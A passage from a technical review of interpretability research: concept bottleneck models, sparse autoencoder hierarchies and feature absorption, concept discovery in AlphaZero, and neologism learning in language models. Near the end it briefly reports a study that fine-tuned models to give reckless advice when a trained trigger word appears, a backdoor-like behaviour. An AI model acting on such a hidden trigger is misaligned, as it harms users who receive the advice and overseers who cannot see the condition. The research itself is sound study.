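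For each triplet, the teacher turns the similarities of the three pairs into probabilities *p* that each pair is the most alike, and the student does the same to get *q*. Training reduces the difference

$$L=\sum_{\text{pairs}}p\,\ln\frac{p}{q}$$

Suppose the teacher gives fox and cat a similarity of 2 and the other two pairs 0. The probability is 0.79 for fox and cat and 0.11 for each of the other pairs. If a student gives fox and starfish a similarity of 1 and the other pairs 0, its probability is 0.58 for fox and starfish and 0.21 for each of the others. The difference between teacher and student is 0.78, and it falls as the student moves the fox closer to the cat.

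To test the students, the researchers collected new judgements from 473 people on three kinds of triplets: three very different things, three things from the same category, and two things from one category with one from another. On the very different things, the original models agreed with the majority of people 36% to 57% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. After training, they agreed 66% to 69% of the time, while a single person agreed with the majority of the others only 62% of the time. Agreement within categories also rose for most models, to between 59% and 63%.

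Training moved the embeddings in line with the hierarchy, although the hierarchy was not an explicit target. Pictures from the same category moved closer together, and those from unrelated categories moved apart. In one original model, lizards were close to some plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds, and training moved the lizards towards other animals. Training also improved performance on other tasks. When the models had to learn each class from a single labelled photograph, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 comparisons.

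An explanation such as "it's an animal" is more likely to be faithful for a network like this, because its embeddings group animals together. But Muttenthaler and colleagues didn't test explanations, and the grouping alone doesn't show that a particular decision depends on it. Human similarity judgements can also differ from a human taxonomy. Many people shown a whale, a shark and a beaver would probably choose the beaver as the odd one out, so this training might bring whales closer to sharks. The researchers also note that judgements may differ between people and cultures, and that their method ignores the context in which people compare things.

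### What "faithful by design" covers

Nguyen and colleagues write that models with built-in concepts are popular because they provide faithful explanations. This is true of the last step. In HypCBM and HIL-CBM, the score for a class is a weighted sum of concept scores, so anyone can see exactly how much each concept contributed, which a post-hoc explanation has to estimate.

The HiCEM's last step is less transparent because its linear layer receives a whole vector for each concept, while the user sees only the probability. When the task was to add handwritten digits, a bottleneck model that passed on only one score per concept was right 23% of the time, while a concept embedding model with the same concept labels was right 92% of the time. The vectors must have carried a lot of information that wasn't in the scores, which is a form of concept leakage. Concept Splitting names some of this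 information, but the design doesn't ensure that it names all of it.

All four models use a large network to compute their concepts, and how that network works remains unexplained. "It has flippers" may be exactly why the classifier chose "whale", but the network may have predicted flippers from the blue water in the image. Testing this would require an intervention, such as replacing the water with sand.

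The explanation also describes the new model, not the one it replaces. On ImageNet, HypCBM was right 58.1% of the time and an ordinary linear classifier on the same embeddings was right 65.4% of the time, so the two must disagree on at least 7.3% of the photographs. If a company keeps the ordinary classifier because it is more accurate, HypCBM's reasons may not apply to it. They would be post-hoc explanations of that classifier and would need the same faithfulness tests as any others.

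The hierarchy may be wrong, especially if a language model wrote it. If GPT-4 had put whales and sharks in one category called "fish", HIL-CBM would have learned to label whales as fish. The label would accurately reflect what the model had learned, but it would mislead users about whales. In HCEP, the same mistake would put "fish" into the explanation of every correctly labelled whale, even if CLIP represented whales quite differently from fish. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a poor hierarchy can lead to incorrect explanations, and point out that curated hierarchies already exist for radiology, skin lesions and species. Using these would avoid a language model's mistakes, but an expert's hierarchy could still group the images differently from the encoder.

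## Hierarchies recovered from a model's own features

Researchers can derive a hierarchy from the model itself instead of starting from a written one. They use a sparse autoencoder to learn features from the model's activations, work out which features nest inside others, and only then check whether people can name the result. If an image classifier groups whales with sharks, this approach could find the group even though no taxonomy contains it. However, a sparse autoencoder's training objective discourages general features such as "bird" or "animal".

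### Why sparsity works against general concepts

Training penalises a sparse autoencoder for every feature it activates. Since every owl is a bird, a "bird" feature should activate whenever the "owl" feature does, although "owl" already implies "bird". The autoencoder can activate one fewer feature by encoding "bird" within the "owl" feature and leaving the "bird" feature off for owls. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this failure feature absorption and proved that it lowers the training loss.

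Suppose a layer has two neurons. The first outputs 1 for any bird and the second outputs 1 for owls, so an owl's activation is (1, 1) and any other bird's is (1, 0). The autoencoder can encode an owl in two ways:

| | Separate features | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| "Bird" adds to the reconstruction | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| "Owl" adds to the reconstruction | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Features active for an owl | "bird" and "owl" | "owl" |
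| Reconstruction of an owl | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

Both versions encode other birds with "bird" alone. If 5% of photographs show owls and 20% show other birds, the average number of active features per photograph is 0.05 × 2 + 0.20 = 0.30 with separate features and 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25 with absorption. The reconstruction is perfect either way, so training favours absorption, and the "bird" feature comes to mean "any bird except an owl". The network's first neuron still outputs 1 for an owl, but the autoencoder's "bird" feature is inactive, so someone who looks at that feature might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't treat owls as birds.

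Chanin and colleagues found the same thing in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. One feature seemed to represent "starts with S", but it stayed inactive for the word "short", where a feature for that word activated instead. Removing the "short" feature made the model much less likely to give S as the first letter. Removing all of that feature except its "starts with S" direction had no significant effect, so the "short" feature was representing the letter in place of the first feature. They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds published by others. It was more common in autoencoders with more features or with fewer active at a time.

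Feature splitting is a different problem, in which several specific features completely replace a general one. In one autoencoder, "starts with L" had split into one feature for capital L and one for lower-case l. This does little harm, because the two features together still cover every case and are easy to find. But splitting can remove a category that matters, as when "punctuation" becomes separate features for commas, full stops and question marks. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the missing category may be the one the model's behaviour depends on. Absorption is harder to notice than splitting because the general feature is still there and looks right on most examples.

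A smaller autoencoder can learn fewer specific features, but it distorts the general ones in another way. In *Feature Hedging* (2025), an autoencoder with only one feature for both a parent and its child learned the parent with part of the child mixed in. In the bird example, a fifth of the birds are owls, so the average bird activation is (1, 0.2). A single "bird" feature that is equally active for all birds minimizes error by adding (1, 0.2) instead of (1, 0), so the reconstruction of every robin includes a small owl component.

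A strong penalty can also make the children disappear. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for this opposite case and calculate when it happens. If *k* children of one parent are present at once, encoding each child costs *λk*, where *λ* is the penalty per active feature. Encoding only the parent costs *λ* plus a reconstruction error of *α*²*k*, where *α* is the size of the part that distinguishes each child from the parent. The parent alone is cheaper when

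$$\lambda>\frac{\alpha^2k}{k-1}$$

For a photograph of three kinds of fruit with *α* = 0.5, the threshold is 0.375. At *λ* = 0.4, which is above the threshold, listing the three fruits gives a loss of 1.2, while "fruit" alone gives 0.4 + 0.75 = 1.15. In a small language model's autoencoders, the balance between parent and child features across WordNet families followed the predicted order closely in one layer (a correlation of −0.91) and less closely in another (−0.61). But adding a parent's direction to the model's activations had the same typical effect on its output as adding a child's, so the experiment doesn't show that the model treats parent and child differently.

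### Three designs that try to keep general features

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, nest small dictionaries of features inside larger ones, like Russian dolls. The first 2,048 features have to reconstruct the activation on their own, then the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. Training adds up the errors:

$$L=\sum_{m}\|x-\hat x_m\|^2$$

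where *x̂*ₘ is the reconstruction from the first *m* features. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains "bird" but not "owl". If "bird" is inactive for owls, this dictionary reconstructs an owl as (0, 0), with a squared error of 2. If "bird" is active, the reconstruction is (1, 0) and the error is only 1. Absorption therefore has a cost that it lacked before.

On Gemma 2 2B, the rate of absorption for first letters fell from 0.49 with a standard design to 0.05 with the Matryoshka design. The Matryoshka autoencoder reconstructed slightly less of the variation in the activations (70%, down from 72%) and took about 50% longer to train. The test covers spelling, where the right answer is easy to check, so it is weaker evidence about categories such as "bird". Bussmann and colleagues also give an example from a tiny model trained on children's stories. In an ordinary autoencoder, a feature for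 female words stopped responding to "Lily" once that name had its own feature. The Matryoshka version kept a general feature without such gaps, alongside features for individual names.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) uses an autoencoder that chooses features one at a time, whereas an ordinary encoder computes them all in one step. The method, called matching pursuit, picks the feature that best fits the activation, subtracts its contribution, and then picks the feature that best fits the remainder. Suppose the dictionary contains "bird" as (1, 0) and the step from bird to owl as (0, 1), and an owl's activation is (2, 1). "Bird" fits best and explains (2, 0), which leaves (0, 1), and the step from bird to owl matches that exactly. HCEP searches in a similar way but takes its dictionary from a given hierarchy, while this method learns its dictionary. Matching pursuit suits concept hierarchies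 because the step from a parent to a child should be at right angles to the parent, as Park and colleagues found in language models. On artificial data with a known tree, it recovered the relations within and between levels better than other designs.

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) builds the hierarchy into the autoencoder. Its H-SAE has a top-level autoencoder for general features, and each of these features has a small autoencoder for more specific ones. The vector for "corgi" is the sum of a vector for "dog" and a vector for what makes a dog a corgi. A small autoencoder runs only when its parent feature is active, so "corgi" can't activate without "dog", and it can use only one of its features at a time. On a language model's activations from Wikipedia articles, H-SAE reconstructed the activations better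 than an ordinary autoencoder, and the researchers report that its features were at least as interpretable.

This rules out the kind of absorption in the owl example, but it doesn't ensure that the children are kinds of the parent. In one of the paper's examples, a feature for marriage has children for engagement, marriage and divorce. These are related, but a divorce isn't a kind of marriage.

### What a meaningful hierarchy requires

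Until recently, each design came with its own tests and hand-picked examples. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, set out common requirements for single concepts, for the structure of the hierarchy, and for the way features activate together on real images:

| Level | Requirement | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Each feature stands for one coherent thing | How similar the images that activate it are |
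| Structure | Children are more specific than their parent | Share of links where the child's images are more alike than the parent's |
| Structure | Siblings resemble each other | Similarity between the images for different children |
| Co-activation | An active child has an active parent | Share of the child's images on which the parent is active |
| Co-activation | The parent is at least as strong as the child | Share of images with both active where this is true |
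| Co-activation | An active parent often has an active child | Share of the parent's images with at least one active child |
| Co-activation | Parent and child get stronger together | Correlation between the parent's strength and its strongest child's |

The first measure, the monosemanticity score, also serves as the measure of how specific a feature is:

$$s(f)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}a_i\,a_j\,\text{sim}(e_i,e_j)}{\sum_{i,j}a_i\,a_j}$$

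where *a*ᵢ is the feature's strength on image *i*, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and sim is the cosine between two images' embeddings. Photographs of owls look more alike than photographs of birds in general, so "owl" should score higher than "bird". The researchers checked this on ImageNet's own class hierarchy, where the child scored higher than the parent on 94% of the links.

They trained six kinds of autoencoder on the embeddings of captioned web images. These were an ordinary one, the three designs above, a second Matryoshka design, and EWG-SAE, which applies different sparsity penalties to different groups of features. The second Matryoshka design nests levels of sparsity instead of dictionaries, so it reconstructs each embedding from its 64 strongest features, then from its 128 strongest, and so on. The embeddings came from CLIP, DINOv2, which was trained on images without text, and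 Gemma 4 E2B, which processes both images and text.

Only H-SAE comes with an explicit hierarchy, so the researchers had to construct one for the others. They linked a child to a parent if at least 90% of the child's total activation fell on images where the parent was also active. For example, if the total activation of "owl" over all images is 100, and 93 of that comes from images where "bird" is active, "bird" becomes a parent of "owl". They then removed rarely active features, small isolated groups, and features with an implausible number of children. If "animal" was linked to "bird" and "bird" to "owl", they also removed the direct link from "animal" to "owl".

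This procedure can't find a link that absorption has removed. If the "bird" feature is never active for owls, "owl" won't appear under "bird", so the hierarchy may look consistent because the inconsistent pairs are missing.

### Mostly shallow hierarchies

The table gives average results for CLIP over three training runs. Each autoencoder had about 6,140 features.

| Design | Features in the hierarchy | Parents | Features on the third level or deeper |
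|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2,120 | 225 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 168 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 99 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 1,372 | 1,147 |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 361 | 0 |

Even the ordinary autoencoder had many features that nested sensibly, with children that were more specific than their parents and similar to each other. But nearly all the hierarchies stopped at two levels. Matching pursuit produced no hierarchies, probably because it subtracts each feature before choosing the next, so similar features are rarely active together. It may still learn parents and children that this way of building hierarchies can't detect, but when the researchers linked its features by a different measure, the result had little semantic order.

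Bussmann and colleagues' nested-dictionary design did surprisingly badly, given how much it had reduced absorption in a language model. Its features responded to images barely more alike than random ones, and child features were less specific than their parents about as often as they were more specific. The two results don't contradict each other, because this experiment had far fewer features than the original and used images instead of text. But they show that a low rate of absorption isn't enough to produce a meaningful hierarchy.

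Only the design with nested sparsity had a substantial third level. In one example, "birds" contained chickens, which divided into roosters, hens and eggs. However, features became clearly more specific only between the first level and the second. For about 1,700 features, more than half of the images that activated either the feature or a sibling activated both. Most of these features were on the lower levels, so some of the extra depth may consist of near-duplicates.

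H-SAE had the most orderly structure, but its hierarchies were the least meaningful. Its children were almost always less specific than their parents, when they should be more specific. One parent responded to kitchens and living rooms, but its children had no clear connection to either, and the images that most activated one of them had nothing obvious in common. Grandien and colleagues blame the quality of the child features more than the hierarchy itself. Muchane and colleagues developed H-SAE on a language model with far more data, and their examples look much better, so the design may transfer poorly to image embeddings.

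The patterns were similar for all three encoders. This suggests that the difficulty in recovering hierarchies comes more from how the autoencoders were trained than from the embeddings, although the encoders could all share some property that causes it.

### Soft absorption

A parent can also stay active but get weaker as its child gets stronger, which Grandien and colleagues call soft absorption. In the owl example, suppose the "owl" feature includes half of "bird" and so adds (0.5, 1). An indistinct owl with activation (1, 0.4) gives "owl" a strength of 0.4 and "bird" a strength of 0.8. A clear owl with activation (1, 1) gives "owl" a strength of 1 and "bird" a strength of 0.5. Both reconstructions are exact, and the network's first neuron outputs 1 both times, but the "bird" feature is weaker for the clearer owl. A user who read the strength of "bird" as the network's confidence that a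 bird was present would think that confidence had fallen.

Chanin and colleagues had seen a similar effect in a simulation, where a parent's strength fell from 1.00 to 0.22 when its child was present. In Grandien and colleagues' experiments, parents and children got stronger together on average in every design, but each design, including both Matryoshka designs and H-SAE, had many parents that weakened as their children strengthened. H-SAE forces the parent to be active but doesn't control how active it is. A weaker parent isn't always an error, though, since a picture may clearly show an egg without showing whether it came from a chicken.

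### Swimming pools and billiard tables

One of the hierarchies from CLIP has a parent called "pool", whose children are swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. WordNet would not group these together. Grandien and colleagues attribute the grouping to CLIP's training on captions, which brings different-looking images together if the same word describes them. If they are right, the grouping describes CLIP faithfully, and it would help a user predict that an image search for "pool" might return billiard tables along with swimming pools. Moving billiards to "games" would make the explanation more plausible to people but less faithful to CLIP.

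The evidence for this is incomplete. The link shows that the "pool" feature is usually active when the billiards feature is, which is a fact about the autoencoder. A simple test would be to compare how well CLIP matches photographs of swimming pools with the captions "a pool table" and "a billiard table". The captions mean nearly the same thing, so a much better match with the first would suggest that the shared word is the cause. Researchers could also look for the same group in DINOv2, which was trained without captions.

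Other odd groupings are probably noise. A parent that responded mainly to birds in an open sky had children for the moon, plants and birds, perhaps only because these things appear in similar pictures. Neither this group nor "pool" would match WordNet, so disagreement with a human taxonomy can't show whether an unexpected group reflects what the model computes or is noise.

### Contributions that add up exactly

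*FaCT* inserts a sparse autoencoder into an image classifier, so that the later layers receive only the activation rebuilt from the autoencoder's features. These layers therefore can't use anything the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. An ordinary sparse autoencoder, by contrast, is a post-hoc explanation of a network that runs without it. Inserting the autoencoder lowers the classifier's accuracy on ImageNet by less than three percentage points.

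The classifier's layers have no constant terms, and each layer's output equals its input multiplied by weights that depend on that input. The whole calculation from features to class score can therefore be written as a sum:

$$\text{score}=\sum_k \text{contribution}_k$$

For one picture of a school bus, a feature for yellow contributes 4.3% of the score. The same method divides a later feature into contributions from earlier ones. For example, a feature for curves contributes 2.9% of a feature for wheels. This is also a hierarchy, but the curve feature helps detect wheels rather than representing a more general category that includes them.

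An exact sum isn't necessarily a causal account, because the weights change with the input. These layers multiply an ordinary weighted sum by a power of the cosine between the input and the weights. In an invented example, a unit has a weight of 1 for "striped" and 0 for "grassy", and multiplies by the cosine itself. For an input of (3, 4), the weighted sum is 3 and the cosine is 3/5, so the output is 1.8. "Striped" contributes all 1.8 and "grassy" contributes 0. But removing "grassy" changes the input to (3, 0), which raises the cosine to 1 and the output to 3. "Grassy" had therefore been lowering the output by 1.2, even though its contribution was 0.

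In practice, the contributions were still a good guide to which features mattered. When the researchers deleted features in order of contribution, the class score and the accuracy fell faster than when they used the other measures of importance they tried. Part of the fall in earlier layers came from deleting a few features that were active on every image, which probably encode an average activation and have no meaning of their own. The contributions remained the best guide when the researchers kept those features.

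*FaCT* also checks whether each feature responds to the same kind of thing across images. Earlier tests compared features with parts that people had outlined, but nobody had outlined things like helmets or a ship's mast. *FaCT* uses DINOv2 to describe the region of each image that activates a feature, and measures how similar these descriptions are:

$$\text{consistency}_k=\sum_{I\neq J}S_I\,S_J\cos(E_I,E_J)$$

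Here *S*_I is the share of the feature's total activation that comes from image *I*, and *E*_I is DINOv2's description of the region. Randomly chosen regions have a consistency of about 0.40 when all the images come from one class, but almost 0 over the whole data set. The final score subtracts this baseline so that the comparison is fair to features that respond to many classes.

*FaCT*'s features scored 0.37 on average, compared with 0.09 for single neurons. In a study with 38 people, every participant's interpretability ratings of the features correlated positively with the score, 20 of them strongly. But the score depends on DINOv2's measure of similarity, so a "pool" feature that responded to both water and billiard tables would probably score badly, even if the classifier used it.

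### Reconstruction error, unstable features and misleading names

Except in designs like *FaCT*, a sparse autoencoder always leaves part of the activation unexplained. In Grandien and colleagues' tests, this error was 6% to 14% of the variation for CLIP and 14% to 30% for DINOv2. The unexplained part could contain something the network's decisions depend on. Matching pursuit had the smallest error on every encoder but almost no hierarchy, so a smaller error doesn't mean a better hierarchy.

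The features also depend on how researchers train the autoencoder. Bussmann and colleagues cite a finding that when an autoencoder's dictionary doubles in size, only a third of the features in the larger dictionary represent new concepts. The rest represent concepts similar to those in the smaller one, but more sparsely. A hierarchy may therefore contain "punctuation" at one dictionary size and not at another. *FaCT* compared autoencoders that allowed 8, 16 or 32 active features, and their dictionaries had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.76, where 1 means identical. *FaCT* also cites a similarity of only 0.5 for ordinary autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. Grandien and colleagues found that the size and shape of the hierarchies barely changed between training runs, but hierarchies with the same number of parents can still have different parents. An analyst could train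 several autoencoders and report only the groups that recur.

Even a stable and faithful feature can get a misleading name. One automatic method gave the name "asheville" to the parent for birds in an open sky. *FaCT* tried another, which compares a feature's activations with CLIP's responses to common English words. When the classifier mistook a basketball game for volleyball, one of the features involved responded to people in sports shirts and another to limbs. The method named them "rugby" and "flexible", even though the researchers had picked the best of three suggestions for each. A reader who saw only the names would think the classifier had found evidence of rugby.

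Naming a feature after the images or words that activate it most can't reveal absorption, because the feature is inactive on the exceptions. If a "bird" feature ignored owls, its top examples would still all be birds. Testing the name requires collecting all kinds of birds, including owls, and checking which ones the feature misses. This test works only if a suitable word exists. If a feature responded to big grey things in the sea, a method limited to common English words might label it "whale" or "shark", and either name would be wrong for about half of what the feature detects.

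## New words for concepts that people lack

If a model has a feature for big grey things in the sea, researchers could teach people that concept and give it a new name instead of labelling it "whale" or "shark". Hewitt and colleagues proposed such neologisms because they expect people and machines to have different concepts. In one relevant experiment, researchers taught chess champions new ideas from a program without naming them. In another, researchers gave a language model new words and asked it what they meant.

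### Chess ideas from AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games, and is stronger than any human player. Yet probes can predict many human chess concepts from its activations, according to *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*. Human concepts may fit some parts of a strong program better than others. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but its deeper layers did so with only 50% to 65% accuracy.

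Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't. Before each move, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations and picks the most promising one. The researchers compared the activations along the chosen continuation with those along a worse one, and looked for a concept vector *v* that satisfied

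$$v\cdot z_t^{+}\;\ge\;v\cdot z_t^{-}\qquad\text{for every } t\le T$$

where *z*ₜ⁺ is the activation after *t* moves of the chosen continuation and *z*ₜ⁻ is the activation after *t* moves of the worse one. They preferred vectors with few non-zero entries. In an invented example with two neurons, the chosen continuation produces (2, 5) and then (4, 1), while the worse one produces (1, 5) and then (1, 3). The vector (1, 0) fits, because the first neuron is higher at both steps. The vector (0, 1) doesn't, because the second neuron is lower at the second step.

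This produces many vectors, including some for ideas that players already know and some that apply to only one position. To find advanced ideas, the researchers started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero of slightly different strength disagreed about the best move. To test whether each concept was teachable, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. It improved much more than when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates.

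The last filter was for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each concept vector from the main directions in the activations for AlphaZero's games, and separately from those for human games. They kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games always gave the smaller error, which removed another 27.1%. Of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would survive both filters. A concept that passes is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones, but some player may still have thought of it.

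Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of the concepts. Each tried four puzzles per concept, studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
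| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which would make the gain very unlikely to be due to chance. But if each concept is treated as a single observation, results this uneven imply a standard error of at least 0.3.

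The study of grandmasters also had no comparison group. Studying any set of AlphaZero's surprising moves might have encouraged the players to look for counterintuitive ones. The researchers acknowledge this but think it has less effect on top players, who look for such moves anyway. They call the study a proof of concept. A fairer test would have some players study one concept and then solve puzzles for another.

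The concepts were hard to put into words. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, which later allowed White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. Players know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing pieces, but the combination was new to the grandmaster. He solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before training and two of four afterwards. Even the researchers weren't sure exactly what this puzzle had in common with others for the same concept. They suggest that a truly novel concept may need a new term, but they taught with examples and so didn't have to invent one.

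### Adding a word to a language model

A language model represents each word as an embedding. Neologism learning adds an embedding for one new word and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) tests this method on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model, with seven concepts such as brevity and flattery. It uses 2,100 examples for each concept, each with a question ending in "Give me a ___ answer", where the new word fills the blank. Each example also includes an answer from a stronger model that shows the concept and one of Gemma's ordinary answers for contrast.

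Training adjusts the new embedding to minimise

$$L=-\ln\sigma\big(\beta\,[r(y_c)-r(y_r)]\big)-\ln\sigma\big(\beta\,r(y_c)\big),\qquad r(y)=\ln\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p_0(y\mid x)}$$

Here *y*_c is the answer that shows the concept, *y*_r is the ordinary answer, *x* is the request, *p* is the probability under the current embedding, and *p*₀ is the probability before training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The first term favours embeddings that raise the probability of *y*_c more than that of *y*_r, and the second favours those that raise the probability of *y*_c at all.

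Hewitt and colleagues measured success by how much of the gap between Gemma's ordinary answers and the training examples the new word closed:

$$\text{gap closed}=\frac{\text{result}-\text{ordinary}}{\text{examples}-\text{ordinary}}$$

For instance, Gemma's ordinary answers averaged 42.9 sentences and the examples for "single sentence" averaged 1.2, a gap of 41.7. A word that lowered Gemma's average to 7.0 would close 35.9 of that gap, or 86%.

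### Asking the model what the word means

The researchers then asked Gemma to explain the new words, a method they call self-verbalization. The training examples contained no definitions, but when asked about the word for wrong answers, Gemma wrote that such responses show "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt". The researchers also asked it for synonyms and posed 12 questions about each word. A stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, summarized the replies in a longer description.

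A model can easily make up a definition for a new word, so plug-in evaluation tests whether the description has the same effect as the word. The researchers replace the word in the request with the description or synonym and measure how much of the gap the replacement closes.

| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
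| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The averages are slightly inflated because figures above 100%, where Gemma went further than the examples, offset failures elsewhere. If every figure were capped at 100%, the new words would average 90% and the long descriptions 78%.

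A high score in plug-in evaluation doesn't mean that the description is accurate, because the evaluation compares only the property that the researchers chose to measure. The examples of wrong answers came from a request for factually wrong or otherwise incorrect answers. The long description was an instruction for Gemma to reply with a randomly selected word or a random string of characters, and to avoid complete sentences. Such replies are wrong, so they scored 127%, but a reader of the description would expect gibberish, whereas the examples might contain a confident false claim.

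The long descriptions may also be based partly on how Gemma answered the questionnaire. Its replies often showed the behaviour they were supposed to describe, and Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini detected Gemma's frequent use of "like".

The synonyms often seem to reflect where training started. Each new word's embedding began as a copy of the embedding for "accurate" or "single". The "short answers" word started as "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. The "like" word started as "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". None of these synonyms closed more than 5% of the gap, so Gemma's answers probably reflected what remained of the old word. Repeating the training from several starting words would show which synonyms belong to the concept.

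### A synonym that only machines share

In an informal trial, the researchers asked Gemma for ten synonyms of the "single sentence" word. Gemma's reply described the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and included "lack" in the list. The researchers then added "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions. This shortened Gemma's answers from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, closing 65% of the gap. Its reply to a request for a tiramisu recipe included "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." Adding the same sentence also cut the median answer of Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had never been exposed to the new word, from 37 sentences to 4.

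Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that produces the same behaviour as the new word although people see no connection between the two. Another of Gemma's synonyms, "record", left the length at 42.8 sentences, so not every odd word makes Gemma brief. But nobody tested how people respond to "lack", and a person given this strange request might well answer briefly too.

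If the researchers are right, familiar words can mislead people even when they describe the model accurately. "Lack" makes Gemma brief, so it would pass a test of its effect on the output, but a person told that Gemma gave "a lack answer" would probably think something was missing. Asking for an "unrivaled" answer closed 25% of the gap for flattery, though a person might expect an unusually good answer. Publishing a word's measured effects alongside the word would help prevent such misreadings.

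### Combining the new words

An advantage of words is that people can combine them, but the new words often worked less well outside their training sentence. For five of the concepts, the new words closed an average of 101% of the gap with the original request, 75% with other phrasings, and 52% when a request contained two new words. Training on a wider range of phrasings raised the last two figures to 96% and 76%.

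Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, found a similar problem in Mistral 7B, another small language model. Their word for child-friendly answers closed 69.2% of the gap on its own, but only 23.4% when they combined it with a separately trained word for short answers. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) explicitly requires that several words learned separately work together without joint training.

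### Concepts that already had names

Most of the concepts in these experiments came from people. The examples of short answers came from the instruction "Be as concise as possible", so the concept already had an ordinary phrase. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry compared their new words with the plain instructions behind their training examples. The instruction did about as well as the new word for short answers, closing 94.8% of the gap compared with 95.5%, and much better for child-friendly answers, closing 85.7% compared with 69.2%. *Concept Tokens* (Sastre and Rosá, 2026) trains new embeddings from definitions, so it also requires someone to define the concept first.

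Hewitt and colleagues came closest to a machine's own concept with a word for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than it does to a reference answer. People can state this property but can't easily recognise it. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the new word, compared with 28% when it was given five examples in the prompt instead. The word therefore captured something that the examples didn't, although people couldn't learn from it what makes an answer probable to Gemini.

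Neither the chess study nor the language-model study turned an unfamiliar concept in a model into a word that people could use. For the whale problem, researchers could collect the photographs that activate an unnamed feature in a vision-language model, train a new word on them, and use the same photographs to teach people the word. If those people then predicted the model's mistakes better than people who had only the words "whale" and "shark", the new word would have improved the explanation.

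### Control, names and computation

Training a word to steer a model's answers doesn't ensure that the model can use it as a name for a concept. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) tested whether two small Qwen models could use new words to recognise a concept in unseen answers and to judge consistently which of two answers had more of it. Words trained only through requests such as "Give me a ___ answer" failed in 11 of 12 cases. Words trained through direct questions about the concept passed in 17 of 18 runs. The test didn't measure how well the failed words steered answers, but the results suggest that researchers who want to discuss a concept with a model should train the word for that purpose.

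Africa and Holmes also fine-tuned larger models to give reckless advice when a new word was present. In their Qwen model, the word itself brought the advice back, but the model's own synonyms for it didn't. Fine-tuning might have changed how the model responded to those synonyms, so this is weaker evidence about frozen models.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports similar difficulties with soft prompts, learned embeddings that replace a written instruction. Asking the model to put a soft prompt into words worked surprisingly well, but the model often replied with a generic instruction such as "You are a helpful assistant" or repeated the request. Sampling many candidate sentences and keeping the best made the method more reliable.

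Even a word that works well as both a control and a name may not reveal how the model computes. Training can settle on any embedding that produces, say, flattering answers, and the model may use a different computation when it flatters someone in response to an ordinary question. To test this, researchers could find a direction that the new word adds to the activations, remove it while the model answers ordinary questions that usually elicit flattery, and check whether the flattery stops.

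People also have to learn each new word. The chess champions are among the best players in the world, but after studying four worked puzzles per concept, they still missed about half of the new puzzles. A new embedding is specific to one model, so its meaning may not carry over to the next version.

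## Explaining activations in ordinary sentences

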